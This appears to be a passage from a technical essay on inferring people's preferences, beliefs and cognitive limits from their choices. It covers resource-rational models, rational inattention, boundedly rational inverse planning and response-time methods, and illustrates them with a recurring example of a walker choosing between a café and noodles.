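Under the Boltzmann rule, a new option always makes each existing option less likely to be chosen. Lieder and Griffiths cite Matějka and McKay's result that under rational inattention a new option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. For example, a new market stall that is wonderful on some days and awful on others may give the walker a reason to find out what kind of day it is, and once she knows, she may go to the café on days when she would previously have eaten noodles without checking.

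### Whether researchers choose the costs to fit

Resource-rational models have more parts to adjust than the Bayesian models that critics found too flexible. Lieder and Griffiths say so in their reply to commentaries on their article. They count up to three degrees of freedom in a traditional rational model (the prior, the data and the utility function), and theirs adds the available resources and the penalty for using them. They regard this as a strength, because these additions are what one would expect to differ between a child and an adult.

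Several commentators regard the freedom to choose which limits to assume as a weakness. Bates, Sims and Jacobs point out that Lieder and Griffiths's article explains decisions by limited time, memory by limited storage, reasoning by a limited number of variables and language by the effort of communicating. They warn that if researchers can count anything as a constraint, they may slide into "just-so" theorising. They would use one limit everywhere, the amount of information that a mental channel can carry, which models of rational inattention also penalise. Lieder and Griffiths answer that some limits concern how much the mind can compute, not how much it can represent, so one measure can't cover them all.

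The direction of a predicted bias can depend on which cognitive cost a model assumes. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2021) models a person who estimates the probability of an event from repeated observations. Her belief is a compromise between the Bayesian posterior and a belief with a lower cognitive cost. With a precision cost, which penalises beliefs concentrated on a narrow range of values, she gradually forgets old observations and overestimates small probabilities. She underestimates small probabilities if the model instead uses an unpredictability cost, which penalises beliefs that make the world look random.

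Suppose the café is closed on one day in ten, as it was at first, and each cost has a weight of one-sixth relative to the distance from the Bayesian posterior. In the long run, the walker's average estimate of the chance that it is closed is 20 per cent under the precision cost and 7 per cent under the unpredictability cost. From the original 30–70 record, a learner with β = 2 would infer u ≈ 0.72 in the first case and u ≈ 0.62 in the second. Both costs sound plausible, and the idea of resource rationality does not favour either.

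In their commentary, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about errors in judging the probability of combined events. One theory is that people average the separate probabilities, which protects them from noise. Another is that they use quantum probability, which reduces how much they need to represent. A third is that they rely on a few samples, which saves time. Each theory has a resource-rational justification, so we can only decide between them by experiment.

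One example in Lieder and Griffiths' reply shows how easily an explanation can be made to fit a known result. Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues had described an illusion with three boxes of the same size, one weighing 250 grams and the other two 30 grams each. People who lift the heavy box alone say it feels heavier than all three together. The reply uses a model that estimates volume and density separately and multiplies them. The model reproduces the illusion if people expect a volume between that of one box and that of three, and a density between that of the three boxes together and that of the heavy box. Lieder and Griffiths call these assumptions reasonable but offer no measurement of what people expect.

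Davis and Marcus, who had earlier criticised Bayesian models, see the approach as a "strategic retreat" from the claim that people are optimal. They argue that in its extreme form, the claim that a brain does its best within the limits of its architecture is empty, because it would be true of anything a brain did. They think a less extreme version is false, and cite people who died taking selfies and parachutists who forgot to pull the ripcord. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a procedure that works best on average will still fail in some situations, so single failures can't refute the theory. This is correct, but it also makes the theory harder to test with everyday examples.

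Their main defence is that resource rationality is a method for generating hypotheses, not a claim that people are rational. Rahnev, who reviewed the evidence on perception with Denison, had accused them of mixing the two. His example is a person who sprints 60 metres but jogs 1,000. She has adapted to her limits, but she is unlikely to run at exactly the best pace. Lieder has at times made the stronger claim. In a summary of his own research, he wrote that he refutes the view that anchoring shows that people are fundamentally irrational (Lieder, 2020).

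The more modest version helps a learner no more than the similar defence of Bayesian models did. A learner that treats h* as the walker's real procedure will mistake any gap between the two for evidence about what she wants. Lieder and Griffiths cite a measurement of this gap from a planning task, in which people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, but their individual planning steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time.

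### Whether anyone could find the best procedure

Another objection is that the best procedure may be too hard to find. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could handle more than small cases. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is intractable in general. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that resource rationality moves this difficulty from choosing an action to finding the best procedure for choosing one.

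Rich and colleagues argue that adding the effort of thinking to the problem makes a person's task harder, because she has more to optimise. If she uses a simple rule instead, something has to select that rule, and finding the one that best balances accuracy and effort is at least as hard as the problem it replaces. If evolution selected the rule, then evolution had to solve this harder problem, which they prove is also intractable. They reach the same conclusion about two rival theories, one in which people have a toolbox of simple rules and one in which the mind is divided into specialised modules.

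Lieder and Griffiths accept part of this. They write that adaptation is itself limited, so nobody should expect people's rules to be perfectly resource-rational. They use the same point against Davis and Marcus: always striking the best balance between thought and action would take more computation than deciding well. A proof that a problem is intractable also covers its hardest cases, and evolution may have faced easier ones or settled for an approximate solution.

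However, a rough answer is harder for a learner to use, because many procedures are fairly good for a given set of values and the time and effort that thinking takes, while usually only one, or a few that tie, is best. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that when many mechanisms perform almost equally well, there is little pressure for adaptation to settle on the best. These mechanisms can still produce different choices. The theory then narrows the set of possible planners without identifying a single one, and it narrows the set least where mistakes have minor consequences.

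### Measuring the costs separately

Lieder and Griffiths agree with their critics that measuring cognitive limits is the bottleneck. They recommend basing estimates of these limits on separate measurements, such as how fast a person performs a simple mental operation or how many items she can hold in memory. When a researcher has to estimate a limit by fitting the model to behaviour, Lieder and Griffiths say the model should be judged by how well it predicts other behaviour that it wasn't built to explain. Dimov would take the limits from an existing model of the whole mind, such as ACT-R, which psychologists have already fitted to hundreds of tasks. The same limit then has to work for both driving and mental arithmetic, so researchers have less room to adjust it.

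Correct predictions made before the data were collected are also good evidence for this approach. Lieder and Griffiths describe a study in which people chose between bets and had to click on a table to reveal each payoff. A computer searched for the best procedure, given the payoffs and the cost of looking. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, it found a rule that psychologists hadn't described before: look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome, and stop at the first that is high enough. A follow-up experiment found that people used this rule, specifically for decisions of that type. The clicks recorded which payoffs people had looked at, information that their final choices alone would not have provided.

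Experiments can also help show which of two limits on computation better explains people's choices. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict which of two rods lightning would strike next. In each of ten blocks, each person watched 200 strikes and then predicted 200 more, with one rod's chance of being struck fixed at a value between 5 and 95 per cent. The best strategy is always to pick the likelier rod. People picked it more often the likelier it was, but they also favoured whichever rod had just been struck, even though past strikes didn't affect the next one.

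Both costs predict this pull towards the latest strike. But people also leaned away from some earlier strikes, and only the precision cost reproduced that. The best account also had to assume that people look for patterns in which one strike influences the next. So the experiment favours the precision cost over the other, but as part of a model that also makes an assumption about what people believe.

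Ma and Woodford's commentary suggests a further test, which is whether the mind has a fixed capacity or can use more, subject to a penalty that grows with use. When the stakes rise, a person with a fixed capacity can only redirect it, while a person with a variable capacity can think harder. The anchoring experiments fit a variable capacity better, since people made larger adjustments when errors had worse consequences.

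Like measurements of β, all these tests rely on knowing what people want. Lieder and Griffiths specify that a test of memory or speed must motivate people to do their best, because otherwise a low score could come from a poor memory or from not caring about the test.

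## Inferring values and cognitive limits together

Outside the laboratory, a learner can't assign people goals in order to measure their limits. It has to infer both from the same behaviour, which makes a third reading of the walker's lunches possible. Suppose she knows that the café is open nine days in ten but is often too busy to think of it. On 60 days in 100 it never crosses her mind, and she eats noodles. On the other 40 she compares the two places and picks the café 75 per cent of the time, which makes 30 visits. With β = 2,

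2(0.9u − 1) = ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

which gives u ≈ 1.72. She prefers the café, as she did when the learner took her for a pessimist, but now her beliefs are accurate and she misses good lunches because her attention is limited.

The arithmetic is the same as for someone who eats noodles out of habit on 60 days in 100. A resource-rational model also predicts when she will think of the café, for example that she will think of it more often when more depends on the choice.

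### One posterior for two unknowns

Let m be the share of days on which she thinks of the café. The learner now needs a posterior over u and m together:

P(u, m | record) ∝ P(record | u, m) × P(u) × P(m)

As with the strength of her habit, many pairs of u and m fit the record equally well. The café is the better choice in every one of these pairs with m below 0.6.

Suppose all values of m from 0 to 1 and all values of u from 0 to 3 were equally probable beforehand. The posterior probability that the café is the better choice is then about two-thirds. If u could be no higher than 2, that probability would be about one-half. Observing more lunches with the same split would barely change either figure.

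The learner can do better when the model ties the limit to something observable. Rawat and Rust describe a method that uses rational inattention in this way. It asks whether some reward function and some price of attention would together make a person's choices optimal, and it recovers both at once. In the earlier example of rational inattention, the walker went to the café on 30 per cent of stew days and 10 per cent of salad days, or 20 per cent overall. The correct formula gives these values for different prices of attention λ:

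| λ | Noodles | Stew | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.19 |

Her choices aren't enough to tell the two rows apart, because they reveal only differences in reward divided by λ. But whatever λ is, she likes stew better than noodles and noodles better than salad. So if rational inattention describes her correctly, inverting it recovers the order of her preferences, which the Boltzmann learner got wrong. To learn how large the differences are, the learner needs a reward of known size, such as a sum of money.

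These calculations are quick because the walker makes one simple choice a day. When someone takes many steps towards a goal, the learner has to work out what she would do under each combination of candidate reward function and candidate limit. With 100 reward functions and 20 limits, it has to solve 2,000 planning problems instead of 100.

People with limited foresight plan a little, act, and plan again, and the learner can't observe their plans. To find the likelihood of a series of actions, it has to add up the probabilities of every sequence of plans that could have produced them. If someone could have any of 20 plans at each of ten points, there are about ten trillion sequences. Researchers either sample a manageable number of them or choose a model of planning that makes the sum easy to compute.

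### Planners that stop early

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used sampling. In its model, a person imagines future situations one at a time, favouring those that seem closest to her goal, until she reaches a limit on how many she can consider. She then carries out her partial plan and makes another when it ends or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random and is rarely very low or very high.

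The learner observes where the person goes and has a list of her possible goals. It starts with many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every step, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step, and it extends a plan only when the plan runs out. This saves a lot of computation because the learner doesn't have to plan a complete route to every goal in advance.

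The researchers tested the method on a puzzle in which a player wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. Three-quarters of the way through each game, the learner's best guess was the right gem 74 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann learner scored 33 per cent, no better than chance, because its planning calculations hadn't finished after 250,000 iterations. When the researchers let it concentrate on situations they knew the player would reach, it scored 80 per cent. The new method's main advantage was therefore speed, at about 0.9 seconds per step compared with 154 for the unaided Boltzmann learner.

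Most of the players were computer programs, and the ones that planned badly did so according to the same model that the learner assumed. With data from five people, the learner's best guess was right 79 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and the learner had only three gems or five words to choose from.

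The Boltzmann model has more trouble with plans that fail. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who wants the red gem but uses her key on the first of two doors and can't open the second. Human onlookers work out her goal as soon as she opens the first door. The Boltzmann learner lowers its probability that she wants the red gem and favors the yellow one, because it is the only gem she can still reach. The model assumes that she planned the whole route, so it assigns a low probability to her cutting herself off from the gem she wants.

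Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of mistake. A person may do something she didn't intend, or temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one. For example, someone who wants to spell "pear" might stack the blocks as "paer". The Boltzmann learner then assigns a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's inferences correlated with onlookers' inferences at 0.87 in the gem puzzle (18 onlookers) and 0.86 in the word puzzle (27 onlookers).

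The Boltzmann model, which treats mistakes as random noise, was good enough for small mistakes. It matched onlookers slightly better than the full model when players in the gem puzzle took a few false steps. It also did well on short-sighted moves in the word puzzle that took only one or two actions to undo. Onlookers inferred goals well even when they didn't know what kind of mistake the player had made. They noticed 81 per cent of the mistakes they were asked about in one puzzle and 70 per cent in the other, but correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time.

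The researchers designed the players' moves, so these correlations show only how people interpret mistakes. In both studies, the learner also recovers a goal without measuring anyone's limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the typical budget in advance, and Alanqary and colleagues chose the typical budget that best fit the onlookers' judgements.

Nobody can list every goal that a person might have in daily life, so *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images as well as text) to generate possible goals from one to three demonstrations. The model writes each goal as a short computer program, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". A planner then scores how rational the demonstrations would be under each program, and the vision-language model uses the scores to generate better programs.

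Given one demonstration, a robot using this method had a success rate in new scenes 34 percentage points higher than one using a vision-language model and a planner without the scoring. With three demonstrations, the gain was 28 points. The method allows many more hypotheses about what someone wants, but each concerns a single task. It again treats the demonstrator's errors as Boltzmann noise, this time in both the choice of plan and the movements that carry it out.

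### Inferring how long a person thinks

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer the cognitive limit itself. Their example is someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue one when the orange star is hard to find. The best route to the orange star is equally long whether the star is easy or hard to find, so the Boltzmann rule gives her the same chance of choosing it in both cases. A model with a limited search can explain why she switches to the blue one.

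In their model, several people share a reward function r, but each has her own distribution of thinking budgets b. The learner chooses r and these distributions to maximise

Σ ln [ Σ P(b | person) · P(action | situation, r, b) ]

where the outer sum runs over recorded actions and the inner sum over budgets. This would be expensive for many planners. Jacob and colleagues therefore use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search that looks 20 steps ahead has already looked one step ahead, then two, and so on. The learner gets the answers for all 20 budgets from 20 rounds of search, instead of the 210 it would need if it started afresh for each budget.

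Jacob and colleagues first tried this on five simulated people who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their learner predicted 44 per cent of the moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann learner. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and the researchers suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. The learner was better at recovering the simulated people's limits than their values, even though it had an exact model of how they searched.

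The next test used 948 games between real people. A speaker and a listener saw three colours, and the speaker had to describe one so the listener would pick it. A speaker with a budget of zero spoke literally, while one with a higher budget reasoned about how the listener would interpret the words. The learner inferred that the weakest pairs always spoke literally and that stronger pairs sometimes reasoned further.

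These budgets seem plausible, but they barely improved the model's guesses about which colour a speaker meant. With players grouped by skill, the model was right 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a model that varied β instead. With games grouped by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the β-varying model, at 82.7 per cent compared with 83.5 per cent. The games also don't test whether the learner can discover what people want, because both players win when the listener picks the right colour.

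In chess, the researchers inferred rewards and budgets separately. They trained a neural network on about six million moves to estimate how good each position was, then held those estimates fixed while they fitted budgets to a smaller set of games. The inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, which is some evidence that the budgets measure thinking. But the model assumes that everyone wants only to win, so a strong player trying a risky opening for fun may look like someone who didn't think far ahead.

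### Treating the reward as a standard

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, deliberately fix the reward function. The researcher specifies what a decision-maker ought to pursue, and the algorithm infers which limits would explain her departures from the best policy. The model penalizes departing from a default action, departing from a neutral view of how the world works, and changing one's beliefs in response to surprising evidence. The inferred strengths of these penalties measure how flexible, optimistic and adaptable the person is.

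They tested the method on simulated doctors who could order another test or give a final diagnosis. Doctors lost 1 point for each test, gained 10 for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for a wrong one. Half the patients were ill, and the tests were right 70 per cent of the time. An unbiased doctor waits for a third positive test before diagnosing illness, because it raises the chance that the patient is ill from 84 to 93 per cent.

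Two kinds of biased doctor stop after the second test. One is too optimistic about what the tests show. The other interprets them correctly but is reluctant to adapt her beliefs to new evidence, and she settles for less of it. Ordinary reward inference couldn't tell the two doctors apart. It estimated that a wrong diagnosis was 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good for the first doctor, and 2.6 times for the second, each with a margin of about 0.3. The true ratio was 3.6, so both doctors appeared to care less about mistakes than they did. Jarrett and colleagues' method did distinguish the two biases, but the researchers had given it the correct ratio.

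Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where clinicians decided whether to order brain scans. The clinicians seemed less optimistic about patients with a genetic risk factor, women and people over 75. The analysis assumed that, for every patient, a scan cost 1 and reaching more than 90 per cent certainty earned 2.5. If clinicians cared more about certainty for older patients, the method would have to attribute this difference to the clinicians' cognitive limits. Jarrett and colleagues present their results as "as-if" interpretations, not as descriptions of what happens in a clinician's head.

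In *Measuring the costs of planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder also know the reward but have better evidence about how people think. Their participants plan routes in a game and click to reveal the reward for each step, so the clicks record much of their planning. The learner infers how effortful each person seems to find planning, including how that effort rises as the person looks further ahead.

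The difficulty of looking ahead matters for inferring values because it can look like impatience. Felso and colleagues suggest that some people neglect the distant consequences of their actions because looking ahead is hard, whereas under another model they would appear to care less about the future. A program could help people who find this hard by looking ahead for them. Clicks provide some evidence about which explanation is right, because they show whether someone who ignored a large distant reward had seen it.

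Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, reports an experiment that manipulated people's planning costs. The method reliably recovered the cost of looking ahead for around 70 per cent of participants. In a further study, the inferred costs did not predict what people said about their planning habits, life satisfaction, regrets or psychiatric symptoms, although there were a few small correlations. This may be because people describe themselves inaccurately, or because their planning costs in one game are only weakly related to how they plan in the rest of life.

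### Attention and memory

Banerjee and colleagues try to infer which objects a driver tends to overlook. Before setting off, each of their simulated drivers forms a simplified mental picture of the road, as in Mark Ho and colleagues' model of planning. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias that makes the driver more or less likely to include a certain kind of object. In their first test, drivers crossed a grid containing parked cars, traffic cones and ice. Drivers earned 100 for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. On ice, the car slipped sideways 40 per cent of the time.

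The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, gave each a bias between −50 and 50 for every kind of object, and recorded 125 trips per driver. The learner recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was much less accurate about parked cars. Suppose that overlooking a parked car would lower a driver's reward by 100, while including it in her picture carries a penalty of 1. Before any bias, including the car is better by 99. With a bias of −50 it is still better by 49, so she almost always notices the car, as she would with a bias of 50. If overlooking a cone would lower her reward by only 10, the advantage of including it is 9, and a bias of −50 reverses it. A tendency to overlook something dangerous can therefore be hard to detect until it is strong enough to cause accidents.

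Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a standard learner could explain inattention as an unusual preference. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and drove over two ice patches about equally often. The standard learner assumed the driver saw everything, but it could adjust the noise, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. The inferred driver was more erratic than the simulated one, sometimes missed the goal, and drove over the first ice patch while mostly avoiding the second. A poor fit like this can be a sign that the learner's model is wrong. The researchers chose this layout to show that such cases exist, so the test doesn't measure how often that sign would appear.

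They then used ten traffic scenes from data released by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The simulated drivers now attended to one other vehicle at a time, with three biases that depended on how the vehicles were moving. The learner reliably recovered the biases of 215 drivers from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. It was given the reward function throughout. Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on people, and joint inference of rewards and biases, to future work.

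Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, turned to memory. Their simulated person can look at an object in a side room and then has to walk to the end of a corridor that shows the same object. At every step, each of her memories of the object disappears with probability θ. She knows how forgetful she is and acts as well as she can:

| θ | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | looks once, then goes to the right place |
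| 0.4 | stays for several looks before leaving |
| 0.7 | leaves, forgets, and goes back to check |
| 1 | guesses without looking |

Lingering makes sense for a forgetful person because it gives her more chances to remember. With θ = 0.4, a single memory has a 22 per cent chance of surviving three steps, while the chance that at least one of four survives is 62 per cent. A learner that ignored forgetting might infer that the person who lingers likes the room, and that the one who guesses doesn't care where she ends up.

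To infer θ, the learner has to consider everything the person might still remember. The work for an exact answer grows in proportion to Sᵗ · t!, where S is the number of possible situations and t the number of steps. For ten situations and ten steps, that is about 36 million billion operations. Zhu and colleagues instead keep a sample of possible memories for each value of θ. With 11 values and 100 sampled memories per value, the same problem takes about 110,000 operations.

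The average error in θ fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and by 95 per cent within 78, and after 100 steps it was below 0.01. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the learner at first couldn't rule out 0.6, because the two rates often lead to the same actions. A simulated assistant then used these estimates to decide how to help. It mostly let people with good memories act on their own, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told very forgetful ones where to go. This worked because the assistant already knew where people wanted to go. Zhu and colleagues also gave the learner an accurate model of the maze and of how memories fade.

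### Recovering both from real people

Most of these methods either are given the person's reward function or have worked only on simulated people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to filling this gap. It used the way people played two games to infer both a reward function and how far ahead they looked.

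| Study | Whose behaviour | Reward | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | mostly simulated, plus five people | goal inferred from a short list | assumed |
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | simulated | inferred | inferred |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | people | assumed | inferred |
| Jarrett and colleagues | simulated doctors and real clinicians | assumed | inferred |
| Felso | people | known from the game | inferred |
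| Banerjee and colleagues | simulated | known | inferred |
| Zhu and colleagues | simulated | known | inferred |
| Kim and colleagues | people | inferred | inferred |

Kim and colleagues' method first learns one reward function together with several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of future steps. It then holds the policies fixed and learns how to mix them in each situation, which allows for players looking further ahead at some moments than at others. The researchers tested the method on two games, one in which 52 people crossed a road with traffic and another in which 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. On held-out parts of the road game, the method's best guess matched the player's action 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the motorway game, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9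 per cent.

The new method's better predictions are limited evidence that it measures foresight accurately, because its mixture of policies gives it more ways to fit behaviour and each policy also uses a learned estimate of what will happen beyond its last step. A player described as looking two steps ahead may therefore still respond to more distant rewards. However, Kim and colleagues found that measures of inferred foresight correlated with self-reported anxiety in one game and impulsivity in the other. Felso's planning costs, from a different task, had not predicted such reports.

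The method also doesn't compute a joint posterior. The researchers found that they could imitate players better by learning the reward function first and the mixture afterwards. As a result, the method can't use a player's inferred foresight to revise its estimate of her values.

The reward function they inferred was consistent with the standard method's. For these games, allowing for limited foresight changed the predictions much more than it changed the inferred values. Both games gave players points for making progress and avoiding crashes, so the goals were fairly obvious from the start. The walker's case is harder, because inferring whether she prefers noodles or the café depends on knowing how often she thinks of the café, which the record of her lunches doesn't show.

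## Data that separate values, beliefs and limits

The record of 30 café days and 70 noodle days now has three possible explanations. The walker may not like the café much (u = 0.64). She may like it but doubt that it is open (u = 1.92, p = 0.3). Or she may like it and know that it is usually open, but think of it on only 40 days in 100 (u = 1.72). Two small changes to her day can show which explanation is right.

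On some mornings a colleague tells her that the café is open. On others, someone puts both menus in front of her and asks her to choose, without any news about opening. With β = 2, she should choose the café this often:

| Explanation | Ordinary day | Told the café is open | Shown both options, no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Doubt | 30% | 86% | 30% |
| Inattention | 30% | 32% | 75% |

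The news and the menus together separate low value, doubt and inattention. The news alone can't separate low value from inattention, and the menus alone can't separate low value from doubt. Few observations of either kind are needed. For example, her going to the café on nine out of ten mornings with news is about 1,200 times as probable under doubt as under low value.

The figure of 32 per cent assumes that the message leaves her attention unchanged, so that she hears about the café and still forgets it on 60 days in 100. The message would more likely make her think of the café. She would then go 81 per cent of the time, which is so close to 86 per cent that it would take nearly 300 mornings, on average, to distinguish inattention from doubt at odds of 20 to 1. A learner that tried only the message would probably mistake her for a doubter. The menus would correct this and also show that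 the message had changed her attention. If she chooses the café on 75 per cent of days with menus and 30 per cent of ordinary days, she normally thinks of it on 40 per cent of days. A message that left her attention unchanged therefore could not raise her visits above 40 per cent.

She could also be both doubtful and inattentive. If β is known and the message doesn't affect attention, the three rates are enough to find u, p and m, the share of days on which she thinks of the café. Dividing the ordinary rate by the rate with menus gives m. Dividing the rate after the message by m gives her chance of choosing the café when she has it in mind and knows it is open, which determines u. The rate with menus then gives p. If β is unknown, the colleague could tell her on other mornings that the café has an even chance of being open. On days when she thinks of the café, her log odds of going are β(u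 − 1) after the first message and β(0.5u − 1) after the second, which together determine β and u. This works only if she believes the colleague and weighs the café's value by the chance he gives her.

### Asking people what they believe

An easier way to test for doubt is to ask the walker how likely the café is to be open. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that economists should routinely ask such questions. They usually assume that people hold particular expectations, because the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Manski proposed measuring expectations as probabilities and using the answers to check this assumption or do without it. If the walker sincerely answers 0.9, doubt is no longer a good explanation, but low value and inattention remain possible.

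A small error in her answer can reverse the preference the learner infers. Her choices on ordinary days imply that u = 0.576/p if she always considers both places. If she acts on a belief of 0.6 but rounds it to "fifty-fifty" when asked, the learner's estimate of u rises from 0.96 to 1.15, which wrongly implies that she would rather eat at the café when it is open.

An experimenter can pay people to answer carefully. Suppose the walker reports a probability q and loses (1 − q)² dollars if the café is open and q² dollars if it is closed. Her expected loss is lowest when q equals her real belief. But this holds only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases. Mr Smith, who gives his wife an even chance of surviving her operation, might enjoy each dollar half as much after her death. He would then do best to report

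0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × ½) = 2/3

which is the same error that Savage's method makes with his bets. An unpaid question avoids this problem but gives him less reason to think about the answer.

### Recording the facts along with the choice

Economists can also infer what people know without asking them, by recording both what they chose and what was true at the time. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, used such records to test whether people's apparent mistakes make sense as a result of limiting how much attention they give a decision.

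In one experiment in the 2014 version of the article, 46 students looked at screens of 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability. One option paid a prize if there were 49 red balls and the other if there were 51. The students chose the first option 75 per cent of the time when it was correct and 38 per cent of the time when it wasn't. So when they chose it, it was correct 0.75/(0.75 + 0.38), or 66 per cent, of the time. If they used their information properly, their average confidence in that choice was also 66 per cent.

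Caplin and Dean prove that choices fit some model in which attention takes effort exactly when they meet two conditions. Each option a person chooses must be the best one given her average belief when she chooses it, and she must not be able to raise her total winnings by swapping the attention she gives to different problems. Suppose one problem pays 10 for a correct answer in one state and 20 in the other, while a second pays 10 in both. The states are equally likely. Someone who is right two-thirds of the time in the first problem and three-quarters of the time in the second expects to win 10 + 7.5 = 17.5. If she swapped her attention between the two problems, she would expect to win about 17.9 with the same total effort, so her choices don't fit any such model, however much she dislikes effort.

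Most of the students passed. Their accuracy rose from 62 per cent when the prize was $2 to 77 per cent when it was $30, and 83 per cent of them showed no significant violation of the second condition. The imaginary market stall's effect on the walker's lunches also appeared in another experiment. People could take a sure 23, or an option that paid 25 if there were 51 red balls and 21 if there were 49. When there were 51, they chose the second option 23 per cent of the time. Adding a third option, which paid 40 with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, raised this to 39 per cent, an increase the Boltzmann rule can't produce.

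The data put only loose limits on the cost of attention. The students made the extra effort needed to raise their accuracy from 62 to 77 per cent for a $30 prize but not for a $2 prize, so that effort cost them between $0.30 (0.15 × $2) and $4.50 (0.15 × $30). This calculation treats the group as one person who values each extra dollar equally.

The main theorem also takes the person's prior and utilities as known. When they are unknown, choices pass the test if they would pass it under at least one combination of prior and utilities. Some behaviour still fails. For example, someone might find out which of two boxes holds a prize when she could have had the same prize for certain, yet guess between the boxes once the certain prize is no longer available. Choices that pass are still compatible with many possible utilities. For the walker, a record of when the café was open would mainly show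 whether she finds out before she leaves. If the café opens on nine days in ten and she can't tell which, about 27 of her 30 visits will fall on open days under all three explanations. If all 30 fell on open days, the learner would need a fourth explanation, in which she finds out before she leaves.

### How long a choice takes

A learner can't infer preferences from the frequencies of noisy choices without assuming something about the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) solve this problem in *Time Will Tell* by using response times, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. Suppose the walker likes noodles better by 0.2 on 70 days in 100, and likes the café better by 1 on the other 30. She usually eats noodles, although on average she likes the café better by 0.16. Her response times would give a learner reason to doubt that she prefers noodles on average,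 because she would choose the café quickly and noodles slowly.

Suppose someone chooses x over y with probability p, which is above one half. Let F_x(t) be the share of her choices of x that she makes within time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. If

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_x(t) for every t

then the average utility of x is at least as high as that of y, whatever the noise looks like. The condition means that at any deadline, she would have settled on x at least as often as on y. Since quick choices come from large differences in utility, differences above any given size must favour x at least as often as y, and so the average difference can't favour y. The walker with varying tastes fails the condition, so a learner using it would withhold judgement.

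If the noise is symmetric, response times can even reveal a preference between two options, x and y, that a person has never compared. Suppose she chooses a third option, z, over x 80 per cent of the time, and z is better than x by d on average. The difference is negative in 20 per cent of cases, so by symmetry it is above 2d in another 20 per cent. She chooses faster when the difference is larger, so those cases are the fastest quarter of her choices of z over x. The cutoff time for that quarter is therefore her response time when the difference is exactly 2d. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make the same calculation for z and y. The pair with the longer time has the smaller average difference, so if that pair is z and x, she prefers x to y.

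All of this depends on quick choices being easy ones. If the walker doesn't think of the café on 60 days out of 100, she chooses noodles instantly on those days and passes the test for preferring noodles. The learner would then reach the wrong answer even without any assumption about noise, because its inference relies on her having compared the two places.

Most work on learning preferences from response times uses a more specific theory, the drift-diffusion model. Evidence about the two options accumulates with random fluctuations, at an average rate equal to the difference in reward r, until the total reaches a boundary at a or −a. A person with a higher a is more cautious. According to the model,

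P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))
average time = a · tanh(ar) / r

The first line is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2a, so choices alone determine only the product ar. Two people who both choose the better option 70 per cent of the time could have a = 1 and r = 0.42, or a = 2 and r = 0.21. The first would take 0.94 units of time on average and the second 3.8, so timing them separates caution from value. (The noise in the evidence sets the units, and the comparison assumes that it is the same for both people.)

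Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show that response times help most when choices are almost certain. With a = 1, raising r from 3 to 4 increases the chance of choosing the better option only from 99.75 to 99.97 per cent but cuts the average response time by a quarter. They prove that, for a standard class of reward functions, a learner's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if it uses only choices, but much more slowly if it also uses response times. Their experiments, however, used response times simulated from the same model that the learner assumed.

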